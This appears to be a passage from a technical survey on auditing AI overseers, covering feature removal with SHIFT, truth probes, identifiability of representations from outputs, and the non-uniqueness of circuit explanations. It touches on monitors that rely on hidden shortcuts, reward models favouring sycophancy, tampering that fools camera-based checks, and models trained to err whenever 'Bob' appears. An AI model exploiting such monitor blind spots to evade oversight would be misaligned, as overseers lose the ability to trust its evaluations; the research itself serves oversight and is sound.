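### The SHIFT experiment

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried this approach on a case small enough to check afterwards, using a method they called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained a simple output layer on the internal states of Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters, to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could get every label right by detecting gender.

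The researchers kept a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses for the final scoring. On this set, the classifier's labels matched gender 87% of the time and profession only 62% of the time. SHIFT then had to repair the classifier without using the balanced set:

1. **Split the internal states into features.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an internal state x as x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε. Each v is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of one feature, usually zero. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to capture, which accounted for 1–15% of the variance.
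2. **Find the features that matter.** If C(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y, its error is m = −log C(y|x). The effect of a feature is the change in m when the feature is set to zero. The researchers estimated these effects from gradients and found 67 influential features.
3. **Read the features.** For each one, they looked at the passages that activated it most strongly in The Pile, a large collection of general text, and at the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, and these mostly concerned gender.
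4. **Remove the irrelevant features.** They set those 55 to zero.
5. **Retrain the output layer.** They used the same ambiguous biographies as before, with the 55 features still switched off.

The table gives results on the balanced set, in percent. The predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender about 50% of the time. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

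| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data with correct labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Looking inside the classifier worked almost as well as having the missing labels. The team later repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-2B, a model about thirty times larger. Removing 43 of its 46 influential features raised profession accuracy only from 68% to 76%, but retraining then brought it to 95%. In both models, removing the same number of random features changed almost nothing, so the improvement depended on which features people chose to remove.

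### Did SHIFT need to look inside the model?

SHIFT was meant to solve the hard version of the problem, but The Pile probably contains passages about male nurses and female professors. If those passages helped the researchers understand the features, the experiment indirectly relied on data that separate gender from profession. Marks and colleagues acknowledge using additional unlabelled text, but point out that they used no additional labels and no other biographies from the dataset. Marks has also argued that the ambiguous biographies alone would have been enough, because a feature that is active only on female pronouns is easy to recognise. Strictly speaking, those biographies can't rule out a feature that responds to "she" only when the word refers to a nurse. Marks considers that hypothesis far-fetched here but accepts that similar ones could be harder to dismiss in larger models with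 subtler behaviour.

Researchers can also describe a model's internal directions without example inputs. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) does this for CLIP, a model that links images with text. The method derives a short list of concepts for each of 4,096 directions from the weights alone. GPT-5-mini rates how closely each list relates to background or location, and the method switches off every direction that scores at least 3 out of 5. The method needs no separating images, but the researchers had to know in advance that background was the problem.

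A more damaging objection is that the task was too easy. In early 2025, Tim Hua's *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* showed that a much simpler method works as well. Hua deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the ambiguous biographies and trained a classifier on the remaining text. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy for profession and 89.2% for the worst group. It used an earlier layer of Pythia-70M than the SHIFT experiment did; on the original layer, the accuracy was 86.5%.

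Hua also found that ten of the 55 features came from the model's first step, which converts words into numbers. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84%, and accuracy for the worst group fell to 58.5%. Much of SHIFT's success may therefore have come from blocking particular words, which an auditor can do without looking inside the model.

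Marks accepted this criticism and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder tasks. If SHIFT worked only because it amounted to deleting words, it might fail wherever deleting words fails. Marks still defends the idea, since few other methods can remove a known shortcut without labelled data that isolate it. SHIFT can also reveal a shortcut that nobody had suspected, whereas someone deleting words has to know which ones to delete. The biography experiment is weak evidence for that advantage, because the researchers had built the gender shortcut into the data.

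Later work has mostly kept SHIFT's removal step and relaxed its conditions. *SAEBench* (2025) turned the experiment into an automatic benchmark for sparse autoencoders. To avoid the cost and possible bias of an AI judge, it selects features using a classifier trained on labels for the unwanted signal, such as gender. An auditor in the hard version lacks these labels, so a good score shows that an autoencoder has separated two concepts, but not that a person could have picked out the unwanted one. *Aligned Training* (2026) still uses this benchmark to compare ways of training autoencoders.

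Removing features also seems to work in larger models. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller removed selected features from Gemma-2-9B and reduced its race and gender stereotypes about professions without harming its ability to recognise demographic groups from names. But race and gender are concepts that researchers can easily name and recognise. An auditor of overseers would need something closer to separating sycophancy from correctness in a reward model, and Hua knew of no work that had done this.

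### From gender to truth

Marks expects SHIFT to fail on the vault problem in its current form. Suppose one classifier labels statements by whether they are true, and another by whether experts believe them. A researcher could still find the features that influence each classifier, but might not be able to tell what they mean. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it. Wherever people can check the facts, the features for "true" and "believed by experts" are active on the same statements, so the features are ambiguous in the same way as the verdicts.

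One possible solution is to interpret a feature by its connections to other features. Another is to start with cases where the bad classifier must process something that the good one can ignore. In the vault example, a classifier that only judges how things look on camera always depends on information about the cameras. A researcher might be able to detect that dependence without first distinguishing truth from belief.

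Other researchers look for truth directly in a model's internal states, using small classifiers called probes. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers often still found the correct answer. For the vault, a probe would have to learn from statements people can check and then work on statements they can't.

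The evidence on whether probes can do this is mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes generalise reasonably well from limited training data, while *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found no reliable transfer between tasks, even with combinations of probes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on a single task can also fail when the questions become easier or harder. This is a serious weakness here because the uncheckable cases are likely to be the hard ones.

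*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but a probe trained on sycophantic lies did not work on those five types. Training the base model into a chat assistant widened this gap. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, so a general signal for truth may exist. But finding it required labelled examples of every type, including sycophancy, and an auditor of the vault has no labels for cases where people are fooled.

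*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Marks's example. The researchers trained models to play historical figures such as Darwin, then probed them on false statements that people of the time believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. In Llama 3.3 70B, the once-believed falsehoods scored 0.43 after the training, while true statements that people of the time also accepted scored 0.86. The training had raised the falsehoods' score by only 0.05, so it was about 0.38 before the model took on any role. The probe distinguished truth from past belief, but it may also have responded to how widely people once believed a statement or how plausible it sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that such probes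 may track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear in text.

They also found that models can behave similarly after different internal changes. After a more intensive form of character training, the Llama model defended 62% of its character's false beliefs when challenged. Another version, which had become broadly misaligned after narrow training on harmful material, defended 56% of the false claims in its test. The probe scores rose by 0.12 in the first model and, for falsehoods about historical atrocities, by 0.28 in the second. The comparison is rough because the two models faced different claims, but an auditor who saw only how often each model defended them would have had little reason to expect the probe scores to differ this much.

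*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes building the distinction into training. The system would treat "someone wrote X" as an observation and the truth of X as one possible cause, along with others such as the writer's intentions. It could then estimate how likely X is to be true separately from why someone wrote it. The proposal relies partly on a preference for concise hypotheses, which could backfire in cases like those the Alignment Research Center considers, where simulating a human is much simpler than translating the predictor's internal state.

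Even a reliable internal test might not persuade anyone to act. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that if a probe flags an action as catastrophic and people can't see why even after an explanation, the probe's reading alone is unlikely to trigger a costly response such as withdrawing the model. Internal evidence could still help people find an input on which the model visibly misbehaves, or interpret a suspicious action they have already seen. An auditor who suspects that a monitor relies on profanity could use the monitor's internal features to decide which messages to test next. In the vault, this would work only if the search found tampering that people could recognise.

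## How much of a model's internal representation do its answers fix?

Probes and methods like SHIFT need direct access to a model's internal states, but an auditor who sees only the model's answers can still infer something about them. Mathematicians can say exactly how much the auditor can infer about the last internal state before the answer. This depends mainly on how many different answers the model can give.

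### From representation to probabilities

Most classifiers and language models end with the same kind of output layer. The earlier layers turn the input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), which is the model's last internal representation of that input. Each possible answer y has its own list of M numbers, g(y). The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The total, f(x)·g(y), is the answer's logit. The model then turns the logits into probabilities:

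p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / (the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all possible answers y′)

In a language model, the possible answers are all the tokens in the vocabulary, and f(x) represents the whole text so far.

Take two answers, y1 = "yes" and y0 = "no". Their probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels in the ratio:

p(y1|x) / p(y0|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y1)) / exp(f(x)·g(y0))

The logarithm of this ratio is the log-odds of the two answers:

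log [p(y1|x) / p(y0|x)] = f(x)·(g(y1) − g(y0))

The difference vector of the two answers, g(y1) − g(y0), is the same for every input. If the model has no other answers, the two probabilities add up to 1, so the log-odds determine them both. The probabilities then fix only one number per input, the component of f(x) along the difference vector. In the M − 1 directions perpendicular to that vector, f(x) could have any value.

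For example, suppose M = 2 and the difference vector of "yes" and "no" is (1, 0). An input with f(x) = (3, 5) has log-odds of 3 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 3, so its yes-probability is 1/(1 + exp(−3)), or about 0.95. An input with f(x) = (3, −40) has the same yes-probability. The second coordinate could encode how profane a message is without affecting the yes-probability.

A third answer, "unsure", can change this. If its difference vector with "no" is (0, 1), the log-odds of "unsure" against "no" equal the second coordinate. The table shows the probabilities when g("no") is (0, 0).

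| f(x) | "Yes" with two answers | "Yes" with three | "No" with three | "Unsure" with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.006 | 0.88 |
| (3, −40) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

A hard label reveals much less than a probability. A two-answer model returns "yes" whenever the log-odds are positive, so the label reveals only their sign. For example, the representations (0.1, 5) and (300, −40) both produce "yes". The attacks that recover a network's weights from hard labels overcome this limit by combining a huge number of labels with knowledge of the architecture, which links the representations of different inputs.

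### The linear identifiability theorem

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, extend this reasoning to any M. They consider two models that give every answer the same probability on every input. The models' representations, f and f′, both have M numbers. The proof takes three steps:

1. The log-odds of the two models must match, so f(x)·(g(y1) − g(y0)) = f′(x)·(g′(y1) − g′(y0)) for every pair of answers.
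2. Choose M pairs of answers whose difference vectors are linearly independent, which means that no vector is a combination of the others. Write the first model's vectors as the columns of a matrix L and the second model's as the columns of L′. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
3. Because the columns are independent, L has an inverse. Therefore f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The matrix A doesn't depend on x, so a single linear transformation turns one model's representation of every input into the other's. Roeder and colleagues call such models linearly identifiable.

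Step 2 relies on what Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition, which requires the difference vectors to span all M dimensions. That takes at least M + 1 answers, because M + 1 answers give at most M independent differences. Having enough answers doesn't guarantee that the vectors are independent, but Roeder and colleagues argue that randomly initialised weights almost always make them independent.

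*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the condition fails, two models with equal probabilities still share the part of f(x) that affects the log-odds, up to a linear transformation. The rest can differ arbitrarily, and the two representations can have different sizes. So for any judge with two answers and thousands of numbers in its last representation, there is another model that gives exactly the same probabilities but whose last representation is a single number, the log-odds.

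Training doesn't necessarily remove this freedom. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study classifiers whose correct label probabilities depend on some underlying variables through a formula like the one above. They prove that if the representation has enough dimensions, the part a perfectly trained classifier uses for its answers is a linear function of those variables. The classification loss doesn't constrain any spare dimensions, which may be nonlinear or arbitrary.

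### Which overseers have enough answers

The smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has 768 numbers in its last representation and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it can easily meet the diversity condition. A binary judge has only one difference vector, so it can't meet the condition unless M is 1. The table compares several output layers on a representation of 768 numbers, assuming that the auditor sees every probability.

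| Possible answers | Directions fixed, at most | Directions left free, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no verdict | 1 | 767 |
| Three separate yes/no labels | 3 | 765 |
| A score from 1 to 10 | 9 | 759 |
| Any of 50,000 tokens | 768 | 0 |

Na's three-label guard belongs in the second row. Extra answer fields fix more of the representation, but each yes/no field fixes only one direction.

A language model that writes "yes" or "no" as text belongs in the last row, even though its user sees only the verdict. Its output layer still gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. If the auditor could read all of these probabilities at the point where the verdict appears, the probabilities would determine the last representation up to a linear transformation, without any change to the judge. A developer who replaces the vocabulary with a two-answer output layer removes this evidence.

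An auditor might instead ask the judge many yes/no questions about the same message. Each question changes the input and so produces a new representation, but Marconato and colleagues describe a condition under which the answers still reveal something about the original one. Suppose a model reads a text followed by "Is the text written in English?" The condition is that the representation of the text and question together is a linear function (plus a constant) of the representation of the text alone, at least in the directions that affect the answer. The log-odds of "yes" versus "no" are then also such a function, so the auditor can use each such question to measure one more direction of the original representation. Marconato and colleagues cite evidence that language models work this way for some relations between words, but an auditor would have to check whether this holds for questions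 about safety.

### What a linear transformation can still change

Linear identifiability is useful for probing. When the diversity condition holds and two models have the same M and the same output probabilities, any concept that a linear probe can read from the last representation of one model can also be read by a linear probe from the last representation of the other. The second probe undoes the linear transformation between the two representations. A concept is therefore linearly readable in all of the equivalent models or in none.

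Distances between inputs don't have this guarantee. Suppose a model represents three messages as (3, 5), (3, 4) and (1, 5). The first message is closest to the second. If we multiply the second coordinate of every input's representation by 10 and divide the second coordinate of every g(y) by 10, all the probabilities stay the same, but the first message is now closest to the third. An auditor who took close representations to mean that a model treats two messages as alike would therefore reach opposite conclusions about two models with identical outputs.

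*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives an extreme example of this in networks with two linear layers. In a task that required linking items to their places in a hierarchy, one network's weights solved the task perfectly while its hidden representations of the items, when plotted, formed the shape of an elephant. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, which can contain duplicate neurons or neurons whose effects on the output cancel out. In a small logical task, two networks that computed exactly the same function had almost uncorrelated patterns of similarity among their internal representations of the inputs.

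Further assumptions about the network can narrow the possibilities. Braun and colleagues prove that if a linear network solves its task with the smallest possible weights, the similarities between its hidden representations are unique. Networks that keep working when their weights are slightly disturbed must use representations suited to the task, but networks can perform well on new data or noisy inputs without such representations. Theiss and colleagues find conditions under which choosing the smallest weights also makes the pattern of similarities unique in nonlinear networks. But an auditor can't verify from the answers whether these assumptions hold, and would need to know how the developer trained the model.

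### When the outputs are only nearly equal

Two separately trained models almost never have exactly equal outputs. The theorem's conclusion can fail completely when outputs are only nearly equal, and the three-answer example shows why. If f(x) changes from (3, −40) to (3, −60), the probability of "unsure" falls from about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 4 × 10⁻²⁸. The third answer fixes the second coordinate in theory, but no practical test of the outputs would detect the change.

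The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, averages the differences in log-probability. It weights each answer by its probability under one of the models, so very unlikely answers hardly affect it. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that two models can have a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero while no linear transformation relates their representations.

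In their construction, all the answer vectors g(y) have the same length, and each input's representation points mostly towards the vector of its correct answer. The second model swaps the vectors among the answers and moves the representations with them. Both models still favour the correct answer, but they disagree about which wrong answers are the next most likely. As the answer vectors become longer, the probabilities of all wrong answers shrink towards zero, so this disagreement contributes almost nothing to the KL divergence. When the researchers increased the length from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linear transformations of each other, never rose above 0.001.

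The experiment with trained image classifiers is weaker evidence because the two models' outputs weren't close. Two training runs of the same classifier had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1. Their representations had a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. One run placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The runs do show that models can perform similarly and still have different representations.

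Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, propose a measure called logit distance, which counts unlikely answers fully. It is the square root of the average squared difference between the two models' logits, after shifting each model's logits to average zero on every input. The change from (3, −40) to (3, −60) gives a KL divergence of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ but a logit distance of about 16. They prove that a small enough logit distance guarantees representations that are close to linear transformations of each other. A small KL divergence gives a similar guarantee if no answer's probability falls below some minimum, but that guarantee is only informative when the divergence is about as small as the minimum. In a language model, many tokens have probabilities so low that the KL guarantee is useless in practice.

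The difference matters in distillation, where a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. The researchers trained teachers to recognise 33 classes of bird and to represent 33 visual attributes, such as the colour of the crest. They trained students on the teachers' class outputs alone and tested whether a linear probe could find the attributes in the students' representations. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

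| Model | Accuracy on bird class | Accuracy of attribute probe | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

The KL student has lost nearly all of the attributes, even though it looks like the best copy by class accuracy. Part of the gap between it and the logit students may come from how well each kind of training worked, because the logit students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues also haven't tested language models yet. Still, a developer who distils a large guard into a cheaper one shouldn't assume that a probe for, say, profanity will work on both just because their verdicts agree. Matching the logits may also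 make the student copy noise in the teacher's logits for answers that hardly ever occur.

Real models are often more alike than they would be in the worst case. Roeder and colleagues found that the last representations of image models became more linearly similar as model size and the amount of training data increased. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) compared two 160-million-parameter Pythia language models from separate training runs. After the best linear transformation, the average remaining error was 13% of the diameter of the representation space. The two representations are clearly similar, but an auditor couldn't substitute one for the other.

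### The computation before the last representation

The theorem covers f(x) but not the steps by which the network computes it. The two models can have different architectures and any number of layers. The monitor that checks directly for a harmful request and the one that first sorts messages by profanity could both arrive at (3, 5) for the same message. Even if an auditor knew every probability exactly and the diversity condition held, those probabilities would not determine the order of the steps.

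A test on GPT-2 gave results consistent with the theorem. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of the model and compared the representations in the last layer and in three earlier ones. The last layers, which the theorem concerns, were much more strongly correlated across the four models than the earlier layers were. This is not a direct test of the theorem, because the models' outputs weren't equal.

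Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers by allowing a margin of error. They call a representation nearly identifiable up to an error ε if it differs by at most ε between any two perfectly trained versions of the model, after a simple transformation such as a rotation. They prove that an earlier layer has this property if the network's final outputs are identifiable and the layers in between barely stretch or shrink distances. If those layers change distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, ε is proportional to √(2L + L²). The error grows quickly at first, so a distortion of 1% makes the square root about 0.14.

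Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on distances is hard to test in real networks, although some common training techniques push networks towards meeting it. A yes/no judge is especially unlikely to meet the condition. It reduces a representation of hundreds or thousands of numbers to a single log-odds value, so two internal states can be far apart while the distance between their outputs is zero.

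## If the behaviour is fully known, how many mechanisms fit it?

An auditor who wants to know the steps of a computation has to look inside the model, and even then may not be able to determine them. Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough for a computer to list candidate explanations and test each against the network's internal values. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and a single output. The researchers know what it does on all four possible inputs, so any doubt is about the mechanism.

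### Two ways to search for a mechanism

In this study, an explanation consists of an algorithm built from logic gates and a location in the network for each gate. Two explanations are incompatible if their algorithms differ, or if the same algorithm is located in different parts of the network.

One search strategy first looks for circuits that could carry out the computation, then for interpretations of those circuits. A circuit is a subset of the neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. The researchers run the circuit without the rest of the network and call it perfect if it still gives every correct answer. An interpretation assigns a logic gate to each neuron in the circuit and sets a threshold above which the neuron's activation counts as 1. It is valid if every neuron's 0s and 1s match what its gate should produce.

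The other strategy starts with an algorithm, such as "(A or B) and not (A and B)". The researchers guess which neurons hold its intermediate results, then test the guess by swapping internal states. Suppose they guess that one particular neuron holds "A and B":

1. They run the algorithm and the network on the input (1, 1). In the algorithm, "A or B" and "A and B" are both 1, so the output is 0.
2. They run both on a second input, (1, 0), where "A and B" is 0.
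3. They return to the first input but replace the algorithm's value for "A and B" with the 0 from the second run. The algorithm now outputs 1.
4. They do the same in the network, giving the chosen neuron its activation from the second run. If the guess is right, the network's output also changes to 1.

Four inputs make 16 such pairs. If the network and the algorithm agree on all 16 for every intermediate result, they are perfectly causally aligned, and the assignment of steps to neurons is a perfect mapping.

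### Counting the explanations

In the XOR network, the location-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 interpretations in all. The algorithm-first search tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

Méloux and colleagues list the explanations of a second XOR network in more detail, which shows where the large numbers come from. One of its neurons has three activation levels, depending on how many inputs are 1. The gate it computes depends on where the threshold lies.

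| Inputs | Neuron's activation | Threshold at −0.003 | Threshold at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | high | 1 | 1 |
| One of them 1 | middle | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | low | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting gate | | "not both" | "neither" |

Both readings of this neuron can be part of a valid explanation of XOR, as long as the other neurons get suitable gates.

One circuit in this network has 24 interpretations, but they use only six different sets of thresholds. The four interpretations within each set differ only in what some gate would output for a combination of values it never receives. Two of the algorithms that fit the network also use the same neurons and differ only in swapping 0 and 1. The totals therefore include differences that an auditor could ignore, but six sets of thresholds remain, and the step "A or B" still fits two different neurons equally well.

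The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. With two neurons per hidden layer, the median was 38 for the location-first search and 8 for the algorithm-first search. With five neurons per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. The location-first figures are underestimates because that search skipped circuits that used 70% or more of the network. No network had exactly one valid interpretation. Training the networks to a much lower error reduced the number of matching algorithms only modestly.

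Méloux and colleagues also trained a much larger network than those in the XOR examples to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its first layers have up to 784 neurons, too many to search, so they searched only the last few layers and found 3,209 perfect circuits there. Any circuit that works in the first part of the network can continue through any of these. But the layers they searched have only three neurons each, as in the XOR examples, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many explanations a wide layer would allow.

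### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues allow that several explanations can meet the pragmatic standard of prediction and control at once. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Each of the 159 perfect mappings has some practical value of this kind, because it correctly predicts what happens when someone swaps the neurons it specifies.

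However, the predictions may stop there. If two neurons each fit "A or B", an auditor can't use an explanation that names only one of them to predict what would happen if someone removed the other. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, drawn from a theory called causal abstraction, that would require an explanation to account for the neurons it leaves out. They haven't tested whether only one explanation would meet it. In their experiments, preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a circuit.

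Stricter tests can at least exclude some explanations. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) set 12 selected neurons in the small language model Qwen3-0.6B to zero while the model answered questions about capital cities. The model's margin in favour of the correct answer fell by 27%, while switching off 12 random neurons had almost no effect. By this common test, the 12 neurons help to explain the answer. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from questions about other capitals, the margin hardly changed. The neurons behave almost identically on every question, so they may supply something the model always needs, and there is no evidence that they carry information about any particular city.

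### Different circuits with the same function

Perhaps many of the competing circuits are different versions of one mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* for five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the right answer is D. The researchers made five versions of the task, four using words from different frequency bands and one using a mix. To find the circuits, they used an automatic method that removes a connection whenever doing so barely changes the model's output. Three runs per version on each model produced 75 circuits.

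Circuits for different bands looked different. In the largest model, two of them had on average only 37% of their combined connections in common. But two circuits from separate runs on the same band had only 39% in common, so most of the variation came from the search itself. Makou and colleagues then tested whether the remaining differences mattered:

- They took the connections that appeared in the circuits of only one band and added them to a core shared by all bands. The additions improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own.
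- In the four larger models, connections that appeared for at least three of the five word sets were enough to recover almost all of the full circuits' accuracy.
- In the same four models, they replaced the internal state for one sequence with the state for another. The model then gave the second sequence's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two sequences came from the same band.

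These tests could have missed real differences, so the researchers also trained small models on a task with two known mechanisms. The first token determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six models, switching off different components disabled one skill and left the other intact. Here the connections specific to one skill gave no benefit on the other, so the method can detect separate mechanisms. A smaller experiment on matching verbs to their subjects gave results similar to those for copying.

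This is good evidence that circuits with different diagrams can have the same function, but it only partly answers Méloux and colleagues. Makou and colleagues themselves conclude that circuits are not unique in real language models either, and that nobody should treat a single circuit as the mechanism. Equal accuracy also can't show that two circuits take the same steps, since all 85 XOR circuits give identical answers. Swapping internal states is a better test, but the researchers swapped the complete model's states between sequences and did not compare one circuit's steps with another's. In most of the models, the swap worked best near the last layer, where the state may already contain the answer. The researchers also didn't look for multiple interpretations of a single circuit, which made up most of the XOR explanations.

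*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) disputes the idea that different circuits are interchangeable. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about a model. They would need to if a company submitted a circuit as part of the documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems. Mahale tested one model, GPT-2 small, on one task, completing sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" with the right name, and obtained circuits from 7,561 combinations of defensible analysis settings. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The most common conclusion placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

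Mahale's circuits also succeeded on different examples, with an agreement of only 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a third of them had just ten connections and got only about half of the examples right, so they would not count as valid explanations by Méloux and colleagues' standard. The largest circuits were right 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of examples, though they still tended to fail on different ones. The study is therefore better evidence that analysts can disagree than that GPT-2 contains thousands of working alternatives.

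Yavuz's second experiment avoids this problem by testing every subset of a fixed group of neurons. The correct answer to "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" is Scar, and to reach it a model first has to identify the main character as Simba. Yavuz ran the model on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and copied the activations of 12 neurons into the run on the harder question, which changed the answer to Simba. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for this and similar questions. The table covers the questions on which the full group shifted the model's preference to the intermediate answer.

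| Model | Questions | Questions on which two subsets with no neuron in common each shifted the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Such alternatives existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model was less confident, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs confirmation. Changing an answer is easier than reproducing the whole behaviour, so two separate groups of neurons that can each change the answer are not necessarily two complete mechanisms.

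### Training a network for more outputs

Méloux and colleagues found that networks trained on several logic gates had fewer explanations per gate, on average, than networks trained on one. They trained networks on one to six gates of the same two inputs, with three neurons per hidden layer and a separate output for each gate. They then searched for explanations of each gate and averaged the counts. With both search strategies, the average fell significantly only up to four gates. They had expected a fall because a network trained on more gates should use its neurons more efficiently and may rely on fewer of them for each gate.

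The number may have levelled off because additional gates soon add no new constraints. With only four possible inputs, a weighted sum of three suitable gates, plus a constant, reproduces any other gate. For example, "not both" is 1 minus "both", and XOR is "A or B" minus "A and B". A last hidden layer that supports three such gates can therefore support all the others. Similarly, once a suitable set of M + 1 answers is known, further answers add no information about a model's last representation.

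The experiment suggests that giving a network more outputs to learn can limit the mechanisms it develops. Those extra outputs were part of the training, so the experiment doesn't show that reading more out of a finished monitor makes it easier to explain. It is also unclear whether results from networks with six hidden neurons carry over to language models with billions of parameters.

*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,400 separately trained small networks that process inputs over time. On all four tasks studied, adding input and output channels made the networks' internal activity more alike but their weights less alike.

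In one of these tasks, the network receives two pulses separated by a delay and outputs only which was stronger, much like a judge that outputs A or B. Huang and colleagues trained other networks to output the size of the difference as well. These networks were more like one another in their internal activity, and in their behaviour when the delay was twice as long as in training, but their weights again differed more. This closely parallels training a judge to return a score with its verdict, but the extra output may not have caused these effects. Networks that output the difference also have to remember more, and lengthening the delay during training, without adding any output, had the same effects.

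Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, found a similar pattern in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Park trained them on up to seven kinds of question about 5,075 cities, such as the distance between two cities, without ever giving them the coordinates. Models trained on two kinds of question represented the cities more similarly to one another than models trained on one, even when they shared no kind of question. On a scale where 1 means the same geometry, similarity levelled off at about 0.85 for models trained on two or three kinds. Better performance alone does not explain the difference, because models trained on a single kind also answered accurately, with one exception that Park left out of the comparison.

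Park considers this partial evidence for the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis, the idea that the more tasks a model must perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. All of Park's tasks depend on the same city coordinates, so the models have an obvious representation to converge on. A safety guard's extra labels may have no such common basis. Even if two models have similar representations, they may use them differently.

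Comparing trained networks shows which mechanisms training tends to produce, not how many are possible. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes networks that had the same settings and gave the same outputs in training, but responded differently to unfamiliar inputs. In other cases, according to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), training favours simple solutions so strongly that separate networks end up with effectively the same one, although the task allows others. If two guards have similar internals, the training method may therefore be the reason, and a guard trained differently could reach the same verdicts in another way.

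## What does training on verdicts alone teach a judge?

What developers reward in training influences which mechanism an overseer develops. A traditional reward model reads an answer and returns a number. A generative reward model is a language model that reads a request and two candidate answers, writes a rationale comparing them, and names the better one. Developers often train it with outcome supervision, which gives each judgment a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't.

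### What the reward leaves open

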